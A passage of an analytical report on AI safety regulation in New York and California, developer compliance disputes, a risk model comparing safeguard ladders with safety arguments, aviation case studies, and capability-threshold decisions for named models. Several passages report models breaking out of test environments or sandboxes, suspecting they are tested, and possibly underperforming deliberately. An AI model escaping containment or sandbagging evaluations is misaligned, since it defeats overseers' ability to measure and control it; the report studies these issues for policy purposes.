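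The penalties are also small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the full duties. The June text also let the attorney general seek an injunction, which could have stopped a deployment, but the amended section on violations provides only for fines. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and consider further publication requirements, but it has no express power to set minimum safeguards.

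### Why write a specific promise?

A law of this kind gives developers a reason to be vague. If a company makes a precise commitment, a prosecutor can later show that it failed to keep it, and there is no added penalty for leaving the commitment out. Anthropic's old security standard, for example, included a figure for the share of employees working on security, which the company only just met. A cautious lawyer would want to remove that figure from a legally binding framework, since a few resignations could put the company below it. The lawyer would leave in a promise to put "significant obstacles" in an attacker's way, because almost any obstacle could be called significant. But the figure is more useful to people outside the company.

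Developers can also change the framework they are judged against. New York requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require the justification to be sound.

Supporters of these laws reply that publication pressures developers to write thorough frameworks. Rivals, customers, journalists and researchers can read them, and a framework that omits biological weapons would look bad beside a competitor's that devotes ten pages to them. The required list of subjects also makes it harder to leave one out. The findings in New York's amendment include a version of this argument, that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust.

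Liability may also help. The RAISE Act doesn't let private citizens sue under it, but it leaves other law alone, so victims of a disaster could still sue for negligence. A company might struggle to justify a two-page safety plan to a jury, but it would find it even harder to explain why it ignored a detailed one. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives companies a clearer reason to keep their safety promises than to make them.

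Some evidence supports the reply, since the largest developers have written fairly specific documents. But OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their main policies before any state required them, when the only penalty for breaking a promise was embarrassment. The better test is whether new versions stay as specific now that a broken promise can bring a fine, and it will take several years of revisions to find out.

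IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the AI Alliance, an industry group, thinks developers cannot foresee every harm and that the RAISE protocol adds "layers of busy work" to the risk management they already do. The first complaint is weak because the text required only reasonable protections. The second is stronger against the amended act than against the original, because no authority can now find a protocol inadequate, so writing one may well take effort without making any model safer.

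### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a developer had followed its own rules came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. That level covers models that could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery of serious software flaws. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own policy required.

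The argument is about how to read a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the risks from a model with High cyber capability in one column and lists the safeguards it needs in the next. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. In the risk column, however, it warns that a model with this cyber capability could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

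OpenAI says that the misalignment safeguards are needed only when a model has both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks the second. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. It told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

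The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the table, because a condition this important belongs in the column of requirements and is not there. Another part of the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, since it ties a report on misalignment safeguards to long-range autonomy.

The difference between the readings mattered a great deal because OpenAI did not claim to have the safeguards. It had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. The system card acknowledges that this monitoring would be inadequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

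OpenAI's defence therefore also depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy. The company relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement, and admitted that it had no robust test for this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and the system card itself reports cyber exercises "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI may still well have been right about the model. Its definition is demanding, since the model must be able to carry through something like an entire cyberattack without direction, deceiving people where necessary. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on attack scenarios with many stages, the model solved none of them.

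But it handled its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it applied the cyber safeguards as a precaution. It also could not properly measure long-range autonomy, but there it treated the lack of a demonstration as a reason not to apply the misalignment safeguards. Anthropic's policy required the company to treat doubt as a reason for stronger protection. SB 53 has no such rule, so each developer also decides how to respond to doubt when it writes its framework.

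California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and does not appear to have announced a case over the model since. If a case reached court, a judge would have to interpret a technical framework that OpenAI wrote for itself, and perhaps decide whether a note in a system card can change the framework's meaning.

### Missing tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project made another, simpler accusation against OpenAI. By then, the company had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed in this framework to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI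 then released a GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but none of the published safety documents for these models mentions a tier.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach, and it says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no assessment of loss of control. That omission is awkward for OpenAI because it disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

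OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks. OpenAI's best argument is probably that its Preparedness Framework assessments are the ones the law refers to, but then the tiers would have little purpose.

This complaint is much easier to judge than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI made a specific promise, so anyone can check the safety documents for a tier. If California did fine OpenAI, the company's simplest way to avoid another fine would be to publish a new framework without the tiers.

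## How much depends on the threshold and how much on the argument

The complaints against OpenAI are about whether it followed its own rules. A company can follow its rules and still release a dangerous model, so comparing the two designs requires tracing how misjudging a model could lead to people getting hurt.

### A small calculation

The calculation below, an illustration made for this report, compares a ladder of fixed safeguards with an argument regime. In an argument regime, one trigger requires the developer to argue that its safeguards are adequate, and someone must accept the argument. The inputs are guesses, because nobody has measured them. The calculation can help show which mistakes matter most, but it can't predict disasters.

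| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P | Chance that a new model needs the higher safeguards | 30% |
| r0 | Chance of a disaster if it needs them and lacks them | 2% |
| r1 | Chance of a disaster if it has the fixed standard | 0.2% |
| r2 | Chance of a disaster if it has safeguards backed by a sound argument | 0.1% |
| m | Chance that testers place the model too low on the ladder | 25% |
| t | Chance that the trigger misses the model | 1% |
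| a | Chance that a model covered by the rule goes ahead on a bad argument | 25% |

Here r2 is lower than r1 because a developer that has studied its own model should be able to choose safeguards that suit it better than those on a general list. For simplicity, we assume that models that do not need the higher safeguards cause no disasters, and that a bad argument leaves a model with no useful extra protection.

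On the ladder, the danger is that testers place a model too low:

Ladder risk = P × [m × r0 + (1 − m) × r1]

Out of 10,000 new models, 3,000 need the higher safeguards. Testers place 750 of these in too low a risk level, and 2% of those 750, or 15, lead to a disaster. The other 2,250 get the fixed standard and lead to 4.5 disasters. The total is 19.5 disasters, an average risk of 0.195% per model.

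In an argument regime, a model can escape the rule altogether, or it can be covered and go ahead on a bad argument:

Argument-regime risk = P × [t × r0 + (1 − t) × (a × r0 + (1 − a) × r2)]

The trigger misses 30 of the 3,000 models, and these lead to 0.6 disasters. Of the 2,970 it catches, about 743 go ahead on bad arguments and lead to 14.9 disasters. The rest have sound arguments and lead to 2.2. The total is 17.7 disasters, a risk of 0.177%.

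The inputs are too rough for the difference between 0.195% and 0.177% to favor either design. The break-even point is more useful. With these values, the argument regime is safer if fewer than about 28% of covered models go ahead on bad arguments. Better tests for dangerous abilities would lower that limit. If they cut the chance of placing a model too low from 25% to 5%, the ladder's risk falls to 0.087%, and the argument regime is safer only if the share is below about 9%.

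The 0.2% risk under the fixed standard includes the possibility that its writers chose the wrong protections. Suppose the listed protections either suit the model, leaving the same 0.1% risk as well-argued safeguards, or fail completely, leaving the 2% risk of a model with no safeguards. An average of 0.2% then implies about a 5% chance that they fail. A poor list would usually still give some protection, so the chance of a serious fault could be well above 5%.

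Each design works only if two things go right. On the ladder, testers must place the model at the correct level (75% likely) and the list of safeguards for its level must suit it (95%), which gives about a 71% chance of success. In the argument regime, the trigger must catch the model (99%) and the argument must be sound (75%), which gives about 74%. The design with the higher figure is safer, regardless of how many models are dangerous or how likely an unprotected one is to cause a disaster. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree about which design is safer.

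### Three judgements that carry the weight

The same numbers show how much of the risk comes from each kind of mistake.

| Source of risk | Ladder | Argument regime |
|---|---|---|
| Testers place the model too low | 0.150% | – |
| The fixed list is wrong for the model | 0.024% | – |
| The trigger misses the model | – | 0.006% |
| The model goes ahead on a bad argument | – | 0.149% |
| Residual risk with good safeguards | 0.021% | 0.022% |
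| Total | 0.195% | 0.177% |

Classification, the judgement of which tier a model belongs in, produces about three-quarters of the ladder's risk. It is also the largest source of uncertainty in that risk, because the chance of misclassifying a model could plausibly be far from the 25% used here. Varying that chance from 5% to 50% moves the ladder's risk from 0.087% to 0.33%. Testers have to separate models that may be very similar, using new tests or, as with OpenAI and long-range autonomy, no robust test at all. A model they wrongly place just below a threshold misses every protection that depends on crossing it.

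The claim that the fixed list will be enough matters less in this example. Raising the chance that the list is wrong from 1% to 20% raises the ladder's risk from 0.177% to 0.258%. The list's writers can take their time over this claim and ask outsiders to criticise it, because no finished model is waiting for release. But the same claim covers every model in the tier, so a mistake affects all of them until someone corrects the list.

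This figure may make real ladders look safer than they are, because it assumes that once testers have classified a model correctly, the developer installs what the list requires. With targets like those in ASL-3, someone also has to judge whether the safeguards meet them. If that judgement had a 25% chance of being wrong, like the arguments in the argument regime, the ladder's risk would rise to about 0.30%. The judgement should usually be more reliable than that, because reviewers know what to check when the target is stated. But a ladder with vague targets can suffer from both bad classification and bad arguments.

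In the argument regime, the risk depends almost entirely on the argument and its review. The 25% chance that a model goes ahead on a bad argument reflects both how often developers write bad arguments and how often reviewers accept them. For example, half of all arguments could be bad and reviewers could accept half of those, provided that developers whose arguments are rejected come back with sound ones. Without effective review, half the models would then go ahead on bad arguments and the risk would be about 0.32%, far above the ladder's. To match the ladder, reviewers would have to catch about 44% of bad arguments. If better tests cut misplacement on the ladder to 5% and developers' arguments did not improve, reviewers would have to catch about 82%.

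Better tests would probably improve the arguments too. A developer that argues its model lacks a dangerous ability relies on the same kind of test that assigns models to risk levels, and a test that misses the ability undermines the argument. Rules that require a risk argument largely avoid the problem of classification only when developers make the more demanding argument that their safeguards would hold even if the model had the ability.

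Whichever kind it is, the soundness of an argument can matter more than the risk figure it arrives at. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the general reasoning. When an expert calculates the chance of a catastrophe, the result is really the chance given that the expert's argument is sound. The total chance also has to include the possibility that the argument is flawed:

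P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The reader's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

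Uncertainty about an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than claimed. Ord and colleagues reply that this hardly matters when the claimed risk is already tiny, because almost any other value would be higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth, and concludes that the upper limit on the risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

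With the numbers used here, if a developer argues that the risk is 0.1% and the argument has a 25% chance of being flawed, the risk is 0.575%, nearly six times the developer's figure. It is hard to say whether 25% is realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and they treat retraction rates as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. A developer's safety argument has a harder subject than most papers, and its author wants to release the product. These are reasons to expect more mistakes than in published science, but they don't show how many more.

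### Cheap caution and expensive caution

If lawmakers set the trigger low, they don't need to know exactly how much compute makes a model dangerous. Suppose they estimate that amount and set the trigger at a tenth of it. Their estimate could then be five times too high, and the trigger would still catch every dangerous model.

The margin protects only against mistakes about the quantity the trigger measures. A company might train a dangerous model with unusually little compute, or distil one from a larger model. A revenue test like New York's could also miss rich laboratories without a product. With the other numbers unchanged, the argument regime becomes riskier than the ladder once the trigger misses more than about 5% of dangerous models. A ladder written into law would need a trigger too, but adding the same 1% chance of a miss raises its risk only from 0.195% to 0.199%.

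A low trigger places a fairly small burden on the developer of a harmless model, who has to write an argument but may not have to install expensive protections. Setting a capability threshold low, or treating every model that might be above it as if it were, is more burdensome because every model counted as above the threshold must have the full safeguards.

Suppose this kind of caution cuts the share of dangerous models placed too low from 25% to 5%, but raises the share of harmless models that get the higher safeguards from 10% to 50%. Out of every 100 models, 34 more carry the safeguards, and 28 of those are harmless. The risk of disaster falls by 0.108 percentage points per model. On average, the caution is worth it if safeguarding one model costs less than about 0.3% of the damage a disaster would do. That comes to about $3 million per model for a disaster that costs $1 billion, the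 lower limit for damage in New York's definition of critical harm, and about $3 billion for one that costs $1 trillion.

Besides costing money, safeguards can block useful work. Anthropic's retrained classifier stopped more jailbreaks but also raised more false alarms on biology questions. Some researchers who ask such questions may be working on vaccines, so blocking them needlessly could make people less safe. Caution also burdens the developer directly, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A developer that sets its own threshold therefore has a reason to set it higher than the public would want.

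### When one company does everything

The calculation treats the mistakes as independent. But the same company often tests a model, chooses its tier, designs the safeguards and decides whether they work. If the company's threat model leaves out a way to misuse the model, the testers will not look for it, the engineers will not guard against it, and the executives who approve the release will not notice the gap. Pressure to meet a release date can also affect every step.

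On the ladder, linked mistakes can slightly reduce the risk, because more of them fall on the same models. A model goes unprotected if testers place it too low or if the list is wrong for it. If these mistakes are independent, at least one happens about 29% of the time. If every model with the wrong list was also one that testers had placed too low, the figure would be 25%.

Linked mistakes raise the risk much more when one step is supposed to catch errors in another. A reviewer who shares the author's assumptions may catch no bad arguments, which would leave the risk at about 0.32%, the same as with no review. A second review inside the same company may therefore add very little.

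Ord and colleagues note that a second argument reduces the chance of error if it is independent of the first. Suppose a developer must give two arguments that a model is safe, either of which would be enough if sound, and each has a 25% chance of being bad. If the arguments are independent, both would be bad only about 6% of the time, and the risk would fall to about 0.071%. To be independent, they must rest on different evidence. Two arguments that both assume novices need weeks of help to make a weapon would both be bad if novices needed only an afternoon.

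If a law sets one list of safeguards for everyone, a gap in the list exposes every developer at once. Developers that write their own arguments will make more varied mistakes, though companies that copy each other's frameworks can also copy the mistakes, which reduces that variety.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification in the United States partly resembles a system of fixed safeguards for each risk level. The manufacturer sorts each way a system could fail into a class such as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, explains that the safety requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training depend on these classes.

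Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. If the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could counter this with a switch, but MCAS would activate again five seconds later. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

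Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four classes. That rating allowed a probability of up to one in 100,000, according to the Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). A "hazardous" rating would have required a probability below one in 10 million, which generally means using two sensors. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one at a time. The "major" rating also excused Boeing from two detailed analyses, one that traces the effects of each part's failure and one that works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. KNKT thinks the first would have revealed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

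KNKT estimates that a sensor failed about once in a million flight hours, which exceeds the limit for a hazardous failure but not for a major one. This estimate is weak because it comes from a young fleet and seems to rest on a single failure. The report also gives Boeing's count of 25 false stall warnings, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one in 10 million hours, close to the limit for a hazardous failure. So a higher rating would probably have helped mainly by requiring the detailed analyses and making reliance on one sensor hard to defend.

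The low rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the movement of the tail and correct it. This assumption followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Boeing tested it in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. As NTSB points out, Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that such a fault sets off. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out how to stop the problem, and the crew on the flight that crashed never worked it out.

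Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. It raised the maximum movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so two activations without correction could push the tail to its limit. NTSB reports that Boeing reassessed the hazard in the simulator after the change and kept the same rating. KNKT says that the simulator tests never included the full 2.5 degrees. KNKT also found that Boeing did not update every safety document, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change.

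In terms of the calculation, this was mainly a classification error. The next class up had stricter requirements that might well have prevented the crashes, but they did not apply because of the low rating. Yet Boeing reached that rating through an argument about pilots, which the FAA accepted, so the regulator still had to judge an argument even with fixed classes. The argument came earlier, when Boeing chose the class, and the rules then required less scrutiny of a system that needed more.

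### The Nimrod

The Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which military rules had required since 2002.

Three organisations had a chance to find the danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis, a Ministry of Defence team had to accept it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave finds in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many it had left that way. These included the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. QinetiQ approved the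 work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

Having three separate organisations gave little protection because all of them expected the same answer. If the ministry's team and QinetiQ had each caught half of all bad arguments independently, only a quarter would have got past both. But Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

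The failure also involved a mistaken rating. According to the trade publication Army Technology, the head of the ministry's team said the case had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. So for both aircraft, someone rated a hazard too low and someone wrongly accepted an argument. But Boeing's rating determined which fixed requirements applied, whereas the Nimrod's safety depended on the case itself being right. A fixed rule requiring fire suppression wherever fuel and very hot parts were close together might have saved the Nimrod without anyone having to write a good argument, if the rule had applied to old aircraft.

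Haddon-Cave wanted Britain to improve safety cases rather than abandon them. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he calls them "invaluable" when used properly. He criticises audits that check the process but ignore the substance, and cases written to show that a system is safe without examining how it might be dangerous. He wanted shorter documents, called "Risk Cases", written in-house with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The government rejected the new name but accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2014), the regulator that Britain created in April 2010 after his report.

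### Where the comparison with AI fails

These cases show that both kinds of mistake happen in serious industries with experienced engineers. They don't show how often, because investigators examined these aircraft after they had crashed. Many other ratings and safety cases may have been sound, or may have contained mistakes that never caused an accident, so we cannot use these crashes to fill in the missing values in the calculation.

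Aviation also has far more experience to draw on. Boeing could count sensor failures over hundreds of millions of flight hours, while there is no record of disasters caused with frontier AI models from which to estimate a rate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that the difference is only one of degree, because the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large trials either and risk management often has to rely on rough expert judgement. The 737 MAX partly supports this view. Boeing had plenty of data on its sensors, but its worst mistake was about how pilots would react. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design.

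AI safeguards also have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them. Unlike a fuel leak, an attacker can search for a gap in a classifier, use it repeatedly and tell others about it. The chance of a disaster may therefore rise after release even if the model stays the same. The calculation omits this increase because it uses a single fixed risk for each level of protection.

Finally, a developer cannot recall stolen model weights the way regulators can ground an aircraft type after a crash. That makes it more important to find mistakes before release, but AI is under less outside control at that stage than aviation was. The FAA had to accept Boeing's safety assessment before the 737 MAX could carry passengers, and the agency still missed the problem. California and New York do not require a frontier developer to get anyone outside the company to accept its case before releasing a model.

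## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Most of the ladder's risk in the calculation came from assigning models to too low a risk level. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly made several decisions about a model's level, and their explanations show how much they knew at the time.

| Date | Model | Ability in question | Developer's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping novices make weapons | Could not rule it out | First use of ASL-3 |
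| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Helping novices cause severe biological harm | Treated as present, without definitive evidence | Extra refusals and monitoring |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Automating serious cyberattacks | Could not rule it out | Cyber safeguards |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Breaking into well-protected systems unaided | Could not rule it out | Tighter controls, some work paused |
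| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | The same | Present | Release with limited cyber access |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | Replacing rare experts in developing new weapons | Absent | Existing biological safeguards kept |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same, and greatly speeding up AI research | Absent | Release, with fewer blocked requests in the public version |

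### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was well below the CBRN-3 threshold but had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work, so Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under the stronger protections even if testing was unfinished. It wanted the protections working before they became necessary, and it expected to find faults in the first version.

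The tests suggested that Opus 4 was closer to the threshold but did not settle whether it had crossed it. Opus 4 clearly beat its predecessor on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside red-teamers thought its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic was confident that it fell short of the threshold. The company said it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might switch the protections off if it found that the model had not crossed the threshold.

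Nine months later, in February 2026, the protections were still in place and Anthropic was still unsure. It described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that any of them was low-risk, but those tests were too easy to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also hoped the thresholds would help persuade governments and competitors to act once a model crossed one, but its case was weak while it was unsure whether that had happened.

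### A trial with 153 novices

A better test is to give novices a laboratory and see what they can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers off. Participants had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus.

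Four people with models completed all three of these core tasks (5.2%), as did five people without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to support any conclusion about whether the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to twice that would take roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had.

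Other results favoured the models. People who had them succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

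Even an exact figure would not have settled whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The CBRN-3 threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly" help, and Anthropic's definition gives no number for that. Two people could accept a perfect trial showing a 40% improvement and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

It is also unclear how well the trial represents a real attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would be serious obstacles. But they could use the models only during four-hour sessions, and many may have been bad at getting useful answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

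The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4 was nine months old. The newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, had reached participants in the trial's last week. Six days after the paper appeared, Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It was writing about a wet-lab trial (one involving physical laboratory work) that it had supported. That was probably this trial, which was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. The trial is a fairly good reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 gave novices an enormous advantage, but it is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

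### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI gives a model a "High" biological rating if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. It first did so in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and the test results were mixed. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments, and worse than the median expert at correcting laboratory protocols. Outside experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

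OpenAI justified the rating by saying that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that small improvements add up. This is a good argument, because a company that compares each model only with the last one can cross a threshold without ever seeing a large step. The rating brought in safeguards such as broader refusals and expert review of suspicious requests, and Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without them. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence as an example for other developers. OpenAI applied the same rating to GPT-5 a month later, again without definitive evidence.

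OpenAI used a more formal method for cybersecurity. It studied past attacks that had done severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding serious software flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It then chose a benchmark for each skill and set a "canary threshold", a score that a model must reach before OpenAI considers High possible. If a model misses any of these scores, it lacks a skill it would need for such an attack, so OpenAI can rule out High. Even a model that reaches all three might fail against a real company, because the benchmarks leave out active defenders and much of the complexity of real networks.

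GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three, in February 2026, but perhaps only narrowly. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On the benchmark for that skill, the new model scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, a difference of about one problem in the 34 that OpenAI ran. The two models tied on the benchmark for finding flaws. OpenAI's leaders also considered other evidence, but a slightly unlucky run might have left the model without the new cyber safeguards. Fortune (2026) quoted Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High, but in the system card OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out.

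### How OpenAI settled the question for Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI faced the same problem one level higher. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's autonomous work for risky actions. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still referred to "preliminary evidence".

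OpenAI had an answer by 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known security flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. While working on these, Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. On the operating system, it gave an ordinary account full control.

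OpenAI could settle this in under four weeks because an attack on software either works or doesn't, and testers can try it safely on their own machines. Testers can't let novices try to make a real biological weapon, and even a study with a harmless substitute took Hong and colleagues eight weeks of laboratory work and half a year to publish. Thresholds may therefore be much more reliable for some dangers than for others. Even Astra's case left some room for judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" critical systems and OpenAI described in detail only attacks on one browser and one operating system.

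### Anthropic's higher biological threshold

Anthropic also became more confident about its lower threshold, which it has renamed CB-1 and limited to known chemical and biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, the company judged that the model underlying both had reached CB-1. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos is for vetted users.

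CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, was harder to judge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts a model above this threshold if it can substitute for one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, and kept its existing biological safeguards on Fable.

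Three weeks later Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. The *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The remaining weaknesses are a sound reason for the conclusion, but the modest difference is a weaker one, because it is the comparison that OpenAI had warned against with ChatGPT agent. If Anthropic judges each model safe because it is only a little better than an earlier one that was judged safe with some uncertainty, the uncertainty grows each time.

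The latest decision concerns Fable and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic gave teams of experts up to 16 hours with the model on demanding research problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders thought the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days in the same exercise for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. thezvi agrees that the model belongs below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not explained what score would have put it above. The objection seems right, because one measure nearly doubled while no report scored above 3 on the other, so the answer depends on which measure Anthropic thinks is more important.

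Testing may also be getting less reliable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the 5.2 models' outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the 5.2 models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model deliberately underperformed when it suspected a test, its capability scores would also be misleadingly low.

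### Changing the threshold

Anthropic reworded its thresholds three times in 2026 without waiting for a full rewrite of the policy. It changed the threshold for automating AI research on 2 April and again on 8 July, and the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May. It said the May change was meant to follow the threat more closely, but did not say whether the new wording was harder to meet.

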